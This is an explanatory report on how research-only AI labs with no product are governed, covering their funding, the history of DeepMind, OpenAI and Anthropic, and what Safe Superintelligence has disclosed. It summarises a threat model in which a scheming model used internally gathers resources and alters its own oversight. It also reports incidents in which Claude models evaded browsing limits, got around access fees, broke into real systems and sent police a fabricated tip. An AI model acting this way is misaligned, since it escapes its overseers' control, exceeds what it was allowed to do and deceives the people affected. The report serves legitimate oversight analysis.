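# Safety governance at AI research labs with no product or revenue

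## AI labs with billions in funding and nothing on sale

A research-only lab develops AI models with investors' money and has no product on general sale and no significant revenue. Investors call these companies "neolabs". The present wave began in June 2024, when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, announced Safe Superintelligence. The company raised $1 billion within four months, and less than a year later investors valued it at $32 billion, according to a survey of the field by Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm with stakes in several similar companies. Most neolab founders are senior researchers who have left Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta or a leading university.

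Much of the law on AI safety imposes duties on labs that release a model or earn revenue. A lab that does neither can still train a powerful model and use it on its own servers. It is unclear who would know about this or who could intervene.

### How many there are

In May 2026 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published a table of twelve such labs in GeekWire. Together they had raised about $30 billion at a combined valuation of about $127 billion.

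| Lab | A founder | Valuation | Raised | Product in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Prometheus | Jeff Bezos | $38B | $16.2B | None |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | $32B | $3B | None |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati | $12B | $2B | Tinker (limited release) |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin | $8B | $2.1B | None |
| Physical Intelligence | Sergey Levine | $5.6B | over $1B | Demo |
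| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | $5.1B | $1.1B | None |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | $5B | $1.2B | Marble (limited release) |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Richard Socher | $4.65B | $650M | None |
| Unconventional AI | Naveen Rao | $4.5B | $475M | None |
| Humans& | Eric Zelikman | $4.48B | $480M | None |
| Ricursive Intelligence | Anna Goldie | $4B | $335M | None |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | $3.5B | $1.03B | None |

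Project Prometheus, which Bezos co-founded to apply AI to manufacturing, accounts for more than half of the total raised. The other eleven companies raised an average of about $1.2 billion each. The valuations also call for some caution. Ineffable's $5.1 billion valuation comes from the second of two share sales, held about a month apart at prices that differed more than seventyfold, according to a Forbes article published in Chinese by 虎嗅网 as *没有产品、没有营收，这家AI公司如何做到51亿美元估值？* (2026).

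Two of the twelve labs are borderline cases. Thinking Machines Lab has Tinker, a tool researchers use to adapt existing models to their own purposes, and World Labs has Marble, which generates three-dimensional scenes. Etzioni classed both as limited research releases rather than commercial products, but outsiders can use them, unlike Safe Superintelligence's work. At the other extreme, AMI Labs is devoting its whole first year to research, according to 虎嗅网's September survey of young AI companies, *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026).

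New labs are appearing faster than existing ones are starting to sell products. Flapping Airplanes, founded in late 2025 to train AI with less data and computing power, raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, has raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, which has 43 staff, according to a Financial Times story listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* feed. In China, Lin Junyang, who had led Alibaba's Qwen models, registered a company in Shanghai in May 2026. By August, investors valued it at about $2 billion, though it had no product or revenue.

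The current count depends on the definition. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolabs, which have raised over $40 billion. Leonis Capital, another venture firm, counts 119 that have raised $94.3 billion since 2024, in a report that appeared in Chinese as 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Leonis includes labs working on robotics and AI for science as well as general models. Most of the 119 had no revenue, but only some had no product. The number of strictly research-only labs therefore lies between Etzioni's dozen and Leonis's 119, probably much closer to the dozen.

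### What can go wrong before a release

A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy can run it. Someone could therefore steal a model as soon as it exists. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) lists foreign states, terrorist groups and competitors as possible thieves. The study, from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, also covers the risk of a rogue employee, who could misuse the model directly or tamper with the training of its successors so that they stay loyal to that employee.

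A second danger is the model's own behaviour when the company that built it uses it internally, for example to write code or run experiments. This work requires access to servers, code and often the internet, which the model can use to do things nobody asked for.

Internal use can also create a feedback loop, in which engineers use each model to help build the next, which is then better at the same job. When a company sells products, outsiders can roughly gauge this progress from each new version, but a research-only lab could go through several generations of models without outsiders being able to gauge it.

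A sudden release would add another risk. Customers and independent testers find faults in a model that the developer missed, and a company that releases a series of modest versions can learn from them while the stakes are low. Safe Superintelligence has described itself as a "straight-shot" lab whose one product will be a safe superintelligence. Stix and colleagues infer that every earlier system, including any that people might regard as matching human intelligence, will very likely stay inside the company. The first system released to the public would then also be the company's most powerful, and outsiders would have used none of its predecessors.

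Stix and colleagues describe two scenarios in detail. In the first, a company loses control of its own system. It trains a model that schemes, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Unaware of this, the company uses the model for AI research, perhaps even safety research. For this work, the model needs computing power, access to the code base and eventually permission to merge code without human review, because it produces code faster than people can read it. It might also gain the ability to alter its own or its successors' weights, training or oversight mechanisms. The model accumulates resources at each step, but staff don't notice because all they see is useful work.

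The second scenario is political. AI that improves AI sets off an "intelligence explosion" inside one company, which gains economic and strategic power so quickly and privately that no government notices in time to respond. Democratic institutions then erode, gradually or abruptly. This could happen even if the model is obedient rather than scheming, as long as a few people control it.

Both scenarios depend on safeguards being weaker for models used inside a company than for released ones, and Stix and colleagues give reasons to expect this. Companies do much of their testing because they are preparing for a release. Safeguards tend to make models somewhat less capable, so staff have a motive to work without them, and researchers already experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Concern for its reputation also gives a company less incentive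 to maintain safeguards when a model's only users are its own staff than when it sells the model to customers.

The argument is careful, but in 2025 few facts supported it. Stix and colleagues could show that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and that Meta had used a code-writing model only internally. They found no public evidence of what permissions such models have inside companies, and they called their own comparison of internal and external systems speculative.

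### Models that acted on the outside world

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, provides better evidence on one of these dangers, a model taking actions nobody asked for. Anthropic has many customers for its Claude models, but none were involved in these events. The paper describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites and servers: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone, got around a token or a fee that guarded some data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency.

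During a July test that involved randomly selected websites, a Claude model came upon a Philadelphia police form for information on unsolved killings and submitted an invented tip. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident.

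Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than an earlier group. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines those four incidents, in which models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them connected. One of them was an internal research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). For research-only labs, this is the most important detail, because it means the break-in happened at a stage of development that all labs go through.

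The problem can also arise without a faulty connection. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

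This evidence doesn't show how often such incidents happen in ordinary internal use. The October report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred, and its findings are Anthropic's own, as Rijo (2026) observed in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. Anthropic was still scanning its internal use of Claude when it published the report. Cybersecurity tests are also unusual because the models are asked to break into something and run without the safeguards that customers get.

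Anthropic's first search for the break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run, and missed one of the four, which dated from January. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation group. Anthropic then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found nothing else as serious. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has since deployed, which blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment as they happen. Anthropic has also switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works. A lab with a few dozen staff would struggle to run a search on that scale, and it might have less reason to begin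 one without an outside evaluator asking for transcripts.

### Why most of these labs may be harmless

Many people who follow the neolabs closely think they will most likely fail. Etzioni expects most of his twelve to return nothing to their investors. Radical Ventures has good reason to be optimistic, but it also says most neolabs will not reach the frontier. In its middle scenario, a larger company absorbs the team; in its bad one, the money runs out and the researchers return to the incumbents. The incumbents can spend far more on computing power, and Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* stressed this advantage in November 2025. A lab that never comes near the frontier has little worth stealing and no model that can automate its research.

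Many of these labs are also building specialised systems, for uses such as three-dimensional scenes, factory processes and robot control, which are unlikely to lead to an intelligence explosion. Stix and colleagues limit their argument to highly advanced systems with broad capabilities, and accept that small, specialised ones are in most cases unlikely to pose severe risks inside a company.

Having no users also makes a lab safer. The public cannot ask an unreleased model for help with a cyberattack or a weapon, and outsiders cannot probe it through a public interface for ways around its safeguards. Much of existing AI policy is meant to prevent misuse by the public, and a research-only lab prevents it completely for as long as it stays closed. Requiring such a lab to complete the same paperwork as a company that serves millions would take up scarce staff time and might do very little for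 safety.

These points are a strong argument against treating every neolab as a hazard, but a weaker one against trying to find out which labs are hazardous. Investors are paying for the small chance that one lab succeeds enormously (Etzioni calculates that a single winner would have to be worth about $1.3 trillion to justify current prices), and that lab is also the one where theft or loss of control would matter. Outsiders cannot tell from valuations which lab it will be. A lab that fails commercially can also pose a risk, because it may already have trained a capable model whose weights then pass to someone else.

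### Who could find out, and who could step in

People outside a lab's management might learn of a danger or stop it through five channels: law, investors, the board, disclosure and staff.

A government can demand documents or forbid an activity only where a statute gives it the power, and a statute applies only once something triggers it, such as a release or a certain level of computing power or revenue. Investors can ask questions before they invest and write conditions into the contract without a statute, but they have less leverage once they have handed over the money. Etzioni notes that these labs tend to get their funding in one large round, whereas a biotech company would get instalments tied to results.

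The board of directors normally has the right to see anything inside the company and to dismiss its chief executive. These powers provide little oversight if the chief executive also controls the board's votes. Disclosure covers what a company publishes about its models and precautions, most importantly its safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Staff see the model every day and can object, resign or go to the authorities. In a lab without users, they may be the only people who have ever seen the model work.

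### The example lab

Laws and proposals that use different triggers are easier to compare when applied to the same company. The example here is a hypothetical lab that has raised $3 billion, spends $1.1 billion a year on research, has no revenue and employs 80 people. It has trained one language model with 2×10^26 operations and uses it only internally.

The model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, is 2×10^26. Converting this to dollars requires assuming that an hour on one chip costs $2 and that each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

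- 2×10^26 operations ÷ 4×10^14 operations per chip per second = 5×10^11 chip-seconds
- 5×10^11 chip-seconds ÷ 3,600 ≈ 139 million chip-hours
- 139 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $280 million

The run would take a little over three months on 60,000 chips, or more than nine months on 20,000. The estimated cost changes in proportion to the assumptions. At $3 per chip-hour it is about $420 million, and it would be half that if the chips did twice the useful work at the same hourly price. Axios put the cost of training a frontier-sized model in late 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude.

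These companies can also afford that sum. The final training run would take about a quarter of the example lab's research budget for one year, leaving some $820 million for salaries, experiments and failed runs. Even Ricursive Intelligence, which has raised the least of Etzioni's twelve, has taken in $335 million, enough to pay for one such run if it spent on little else. Having the money does not show that any of the twelve has trained a model of that size. At its present rate of spending, the example lab can operate for about two years and nine months before it needs a customer or another investor.

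## DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic before they had products

A research-only lab that stays in business eventually finds a customer, a buyer or a much larger investor, as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all did. Before it had anything to sell, each of the three made arrangements to keep commercial pressure from deciding what happened to its most powerful systems. Their history is the best available test of the common suspicion that safeguards today's neolabs adopt before they have revenue will not last once they start making money.

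### DeepMind's ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, which gave the lab computing power and a steady income. In return, the founders wanted limits on Google. According to 9to5Google, which drew on an article in the magazine 1843, the two companies had signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. It also gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind might build, meaning roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work.

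These terms were unusually strong because the board's authority depended on a system existing, so it would have covered a model that DeepMind used only internally and never sold.

Outsiders know almost nothing about what the board did. DeepMind declined to name the members, who were rumoured to include its three founders, and no decision by the board has become public. 9to5Google thought the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing, but only the two companies had signed it. After the sale, DeepMind would have had to enforce it against its parent company, which also funded it.

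DeepMind's managers kept negotiating with Google for greater independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that Google's parent, Alphabet, had called off the talks in April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, as it tried to catch up with ChatGPT.

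The founders had also wanted to keep their technology out of weapons. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary from 2026, describes Google's agreement to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. It argues that Hassabis sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing like this would happen. Alex Turner, a researcher who has since resigned, tried and failed to prevent the agreement. Because the 2014 terms are still secret, outsiders can't tell whether Google broke a binding promise, made one that had since expired, or never made one in writing.

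### OpenAI's non-profit years

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. It had no shareholders who could demand a return, and its directors had a duty to pursue its mission of making AI benefit humanity. In the United States, state attorneys general supervise charities and can sue to keep them to their charitable purpose. A few of them therefore had some authority over OpenAI years before it had a product, although they made little visible use of it for most of the following decade.

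In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, which committed it to stop competing with and start helping any project that came close to building AGI first, if that project had compatible values and a concern for safety. It suggested that the trigger could be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. The Charter was a public statement, not a contract, so in practice only OpenAI's own board could hold it to this commitment.

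OpenAI also experimented with holding back a model. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers thought the fears were exaggerated, but OpenAI alone decided when to release each version.

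Donations could not pay for the computing power that OpenAI wanted, so in March 2019 it created a for-profit arm under the non-profit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Only a minority of the directors could hold a stake in the new arm, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests conflicted with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

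OpenAI released the first commercial product in June 2020, when it began offering access to its models over the internet. Because it kept the weights on its own servers, it could cut off customers who misused the models, which gave it more control over misuse than publishing the weights would have. Selling access also gave the company a commercial incentive to keep its customers.

### The board dismisses Sam Altman

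Through all these changes the non-profit's board kept the right to dismiss the chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board's six members were then Altman, Sutskever, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Brockman, who had not been at the meeting, lost his position as chairman and resigned within hours.

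Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe how quickly the decision lost support. By the next day, investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return, and sources reported that the board itself wanted him back. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, served as interim chief executive for two days before the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch. On 20 November Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI lab there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Microsoft had assured all the staff that it had jobs for them.

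By 22 November Altman was chief executive again. D'Angelo was the only member of the old board to keep a seat. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him as new members, and Altman later rejoined the board.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but their decision was overturned without going to court. A lab's main assets are its staff and its computing power, and Microsoft was able to offer the staff jobs within three days. Employees also had a financial interest in the for-profit arm's success. The example lab, with 80 people, would be even more exposed, because a large competitor could easily afford to hire all of them. If its directors dismissed the chief executive, they could be left with model weights and no staff to run them.

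However, *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to a concern about safety, so the episode was not a straightforward defeat for safety. One source whom Fan and Nguyen cite did describe a conflict between Altman and Brockman, who favoured commercialisation, and Sutskever and his allies, who favoured the non-profit mission. But the board never pointed to a dangerous model. If it had shown the staff evidence of one, more of them might have taken its side.

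Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, who now runs Thinking Machines Lab, were both at OpenAI when its board removed co-founder Sam Altman and pressure from staff helped bring him back.

### What the attorneys general preserved

In October 2025 OpenAI converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The conversion ended the cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the shares.

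Under earlier proposals, OpenAI's non-profit foundation would mainly have given out charitable grants and had little control over the business. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the final settlement offers stronger protection. OpenAI agreed in a memorandum with California's attorney general that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

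California's attorney general had a say over OpenAI in 2025 because it had started as a charity in 2015. If Altman and his co-founders had set up an ordinary start-up instead, the attorney general would have had no charitable assets to protect. This is a rare example of a safeguard from a lab's research years giving a public official real influence over a company with enormous revenue.

Aprill still has doubts about how the foundation will behave. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board, where the prospect of profit could sway them, and OpenAI publishes little that would let outsiders judge the foundation's conduct. The overlap has two partial exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the foundation in September 2026, attends the company's board without a vote. Ordinarily,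 Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

A research-only lab that copied this arrangement would also need to adapt it. The committee's strongest power is to halt a release, and the example lab has no release planned, so its committee might have nothing to halt unless it could also restrict training and internal use.

### Anthropic's trust

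A group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. In the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, the company had a first version of Claude and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic may have missed the chance to launch the first popular chatbot by waiting. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. The delay lasted less than a year, and nobody outside management had the power to extend it.

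The Long-Term Benefit Trust was an attempt at a more durable arrangement. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, investors agreed to an early version, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", in the documents for the company's first large funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic redesigned it in the meantime. The Trust received its legal form in May 2023, two months after Claude's release, so its exact terms were settled only after Anthropic had a product.

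The Trust has five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It holds Class T shares, a special class that exists to elect directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explain the original terms, which they helped to draft as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The Trust would choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The final step would come by 24 May 2027, or sooner if Anthropic raised enough money. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the wording, which set the earlier date at eight months after the board determined that the total had reached $6 billion. The founders thus tied growth in the Trust's power to the company's commercial success, which is thought to destroy safeguards.

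For a lab without a product, the trustees' access to information may matter as much as their votes. They can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, although the company may withhold some things, such as customers' confidential information. They also receive advance notice of certain major decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) includes the transfer of a sufficiently capable model among these. In practice, Anthropic also sends the trustees reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it. None of this depends on having customers, so a trust with the same rights at the example lab could ask about its unreleased model on the day training ended.

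The Trust's independence has limits. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who now choose their own successors but must consult the company's directors and chief executive. Only the company and groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement, even though the Trust exists for the public's benefit. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe" for an experimental design, and raised the required majority in steps as the Trust gained power.

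*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique of these provisions, argues that it would have been easy to write a trust agreement that left the trustees with no practical power, even by accident. The actual agreement was secret, and OpenAI had already shown that power inside an AI company may not match the documents. In early October 2026 the agreement was still not public, and loops had to reconstruct much of the structure from the certificate of incorporation.

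By that time the Trust had the right to choose four of the seven directors, but it had filled only three of those seats. Jay Kreps, one of its earlier choices, had resigned in May, and the trustees had delayed replacing him. The six remaining directors could therefore have split three against three, in which case the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have had the deciding vote.

### What the stock market listing changed

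Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The listing left the Trust's four seats in place and gave the founders more control over almost everything else.

| | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Four directors | Trust | Trust, with a possible employee vote on one |
| Two directors | Common shareholders | Founders' share |
| One director | Preferred investors | Founders' share |
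| Other shareholder votes | Shareholders, by class | Founders' share has 50.1% |

A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the single Class F share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that companies file before selling shares to the public, this share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters and no claim to profits. Selling more shares to the public can't dilute it. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in that company for 90 days, and if most of them cannot agree on a vote, its vote follows the public's, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Founder control of this kind is common among technology companies, but its effect on the Trust is less familiar.

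The main new restraint applies to one of the Trust's four directors. If the trustees choose this "designated" director, or remove the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. The Trust therefore controls three of the seven seats outright, and needs the agreement of the committee or the employees to fill the fourth. Nasdaq normally requires nominating committee members to be independent directors, but exempts Anthropic because the Trust controls the board, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The exemption allows Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, to sit on the committee.

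Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as their share exists. It is hard to regard a staff vote as a formality after November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with the chief executive against the board. Anthropic's staff might see things differently, and could be useful allies to the trustees if they were worried about a dangerous model. But the provision gives the final decision on the deciding seat to people whose wealth is tied to the share price.

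The Trust also has no direct authority over products. In the S-1, Anthropic denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. The trustees can appoint directors who oppose a release and remove directors who support it, apart from the restriction on the designated seat. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions, but this is true only indirectly, if at all.

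Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains. Christiano, another of the five, is now at the OpenAI Foundation. Shah now serves with Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat is vacant. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. However, two directors whom the Trust selected, Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and the former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's new safety and risk committee.

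### Whether the early safeguards survived

DeepMind's history supports the suspicion that early safeguards do not last. Its founders negotiated a contract with Google, the lab's buyer, then sought more independence and failed to get it. Google eventually merged the lab into its own research organisation. The ethics board may still formally exist, to act only once a system counts as AGI, but there is no sign that it has ever restrained Google.

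Anthropic is evidence against the suspicion, at least for now. The idea of a trust dates from 2021, and the Trust chose more directors as the company grew. It still has the right to choose most of them, at a company with revenue of $16.8 billion in one quarter, although the listing weakened it slightly. But no public record shows the trustees using their power against the founders, so their strength is unknown. OpenAI's board also still had formal control in October 2023, after eight years, a product and billions of dollars from Microsoft. When the board used that control a month later, it lost it within five days.

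OpenAI falls between DeepMind and Anthropic in how much of its early governance has survived. The cap on profits is gone and the board lost its one major confrontation, but the non-profit still appoints the directors, backed by an agreement with a state government. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, management decisions fared worse than legal structures. Anthropic stopped withholding Claude when it had a product to launch. OpenAI finished the staged release of GPT-2 seven months before its first product, so revenue can't explain why that restriction ended.

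Three cases cannot establish a rule. If they were a random sample and only Anthropic had kept its safeguards, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of labs that keep their safeguards would run from about 1 per cent to 91 per cent. They are not a random sample, because all three labs became famous and rich, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and could learn from its arrangements. There is also no comparison group of similar labs that adopted no safeguards.

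The history of the three labs fits the explanation that safeguards last when someone outside the company can enforce them, as California's attorney general could at OpenAI. It also fits a simpler explanation. Only DeepMind sold itself to a larger company, and a buyer that owns all the shares can eventually abandon almost any promise. DeepMind is therefore the closest precedent for a neolab that a larger company absorbs, even if the neolab's founders have copied Anthropic's trust.

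## Safe Superintelligence: what outsiders can know about it

Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2025, but Ilya Sutskever turned it down. SSI therefore has no parent company that could abandon its early promises, as Google could with DeepMind's. But outsiders can't judge how reliable those promises are, because SSI has never named its directors or explained who could intervene if its research became dangerous.

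### Funding and founders

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after taking part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman. On 19 June he announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). Eleven weeks later they had raised $1 billion. Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025), the company's news page, lists Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and DST Global among the investors. The investors valued the company at $5 billion, according to Fudzilla's *Safe superintelligence raises a billion* (2024).

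Greenoaks, another investment firm, led a second round of $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. That chronology comes from *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch. SSI's valuation had risen more than sixfold in seven months, during which the company published no research.

Sutskever later said that Meta made its offer while SSI was raising money at the $32 billion valuation. He said he refused, but that Gross "in some sense said yes". *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, a critical commentary, quotes the remark in full. Gross, who had been in charge of fundraising and computing power, left on 29 June 2025 for Meta's new superintelligence lab. Sutskever became chief executive, and Levy became president. Gross is one of the few people who have seen SSI's work from the inside and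 left, but his farewell message contained only praise. He wrote "I expect miracles to follow", according to CTech's *I expect miracles*.

Sutskever says nobody else left SSI for Meta. SSI's staff are evidently harder to poach than OpenAI's were in November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. This protects SSI from a competitor and could also protect Sutskever from his own board, since the technical team reports to him.

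### Nvidia's investment

On 27 July 2026, SSI and Nvidia announced a long-term partnership. Nvidia made what the two companies called a substantial investment and gave SSI access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform. SSI wrote on X that its research had become worth scaling and that the money would therefore "10x our compute in the next 12 months" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

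Neither company disclosed the sum. Verdict attributes the usual figure of $5 billion to Bloomberg, but SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites Bloomberg only for "multiple billions of dollars", so estimates of SSI's total funding also differ. SiliconANGLE reports more than $7 billion, citing the data company PitchBook, while FutureSearch reports about $8 billion, taking the $5 billion as fact. Sutskever himself has confirmed only the first $3 billion.

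A tenfold increase is also hard to interpret when the starting point is secret. SSI's funding sets a rough limit on what it could have done already. Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer at a training run of 10^26 operations. At the prices assumed for the example lab, such a run costs about $140 million, less than 5 per cent of the $3 billion SSI had raised by April 2025. SSI could easily have afforded one, but there is no public evidence of whether it has carried one out.

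FutureSearch's median forecast is that SSI will have 0.29 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2028. If each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that would power roughly 200,000 chips, enough to repeat the example lab's training run in about four weeks. Newer chips would be faster because they do more work per watt. The forecast could be far off, but SSI is clearly moving from experiments to large-scale training, which makes theft and internal use more serious concerns than they were in 2024.

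### The model expected in August

In early August 2026, Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides Management has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company would release its first model that month. Later in August, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, posted that he had just gained access to a new model, which he didn't name, and that it would be the year's most important release. Because his firm is also an SSI investor, many people concluded that the model was Sutskever's (凤凰网, *Ilya新模型要来了？*, 2026).

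Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported a further rumour that SSI had already launched the model secretly and that people close to Sutskever were testing it. SSI confirmed none of this. If the rumour were true, SSI would have released the model in the broad sense, by letting people outside the company use it, without the public knowing it existed.

By 14 November 2026, SSI had released no model, product, research paper or demonstration, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). It had therefore published none of the safety documents that companies often release with a new model.

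FutureSearch's forecasts show how little information outsiders have about SSI. In August it put the chance that SSI would release or announce anything by the end of the year at 38 per cent. By mid-November it had cut this to 5 per cent, although SSI had said nothing in the meantime. An investor's remark on a podcast, which was about the best evidence available, turned out to be wrong. FutureSearch thinks the most likely outcome, at 42 per cent, is that SSI will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

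### What SSI has published about safety

In August 2025, Safe Superintelligence's front page had a little over 200 words, most of them from its founding statement. The statement describes safety and capabilities as technical problems to solve "in tandem". The company wants to advance capabilities rapidly but promises that safety will always stay ahead. It doesn't explain how it measures safety or capabilities, or what it would do if capabilities got ahead. A safety framework is supposed to answer those questions, and a lab can write one before it has customers, as the coding start-up Magic did. SB 53 requires a published framework only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

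| Subject | Public record |
|---|---|
| Purpose | One product, a safe superintelligence |
| Safety policy | A promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities |
| Safety framework | None published |
| Test results | None published |
| Outside evaluations | None announced |
| Managers | Sutskever, chief executive; Levy, president |
| Directors | Not named |
| Legal form | A corporation; no word on public benefit status |
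| Investors | Several named; size of Nvidia's stake withheld |
| Computing power | A tenfold increase from an unknown amount |

SSI's front page contained none of the missing items. Its updates page didn't contain them either in December 2025, when it had only two posts, one on the first funding round and one on Gross's departure. As of mid-November 2026, SSI had posted nothing there since the Nvidia announcement.

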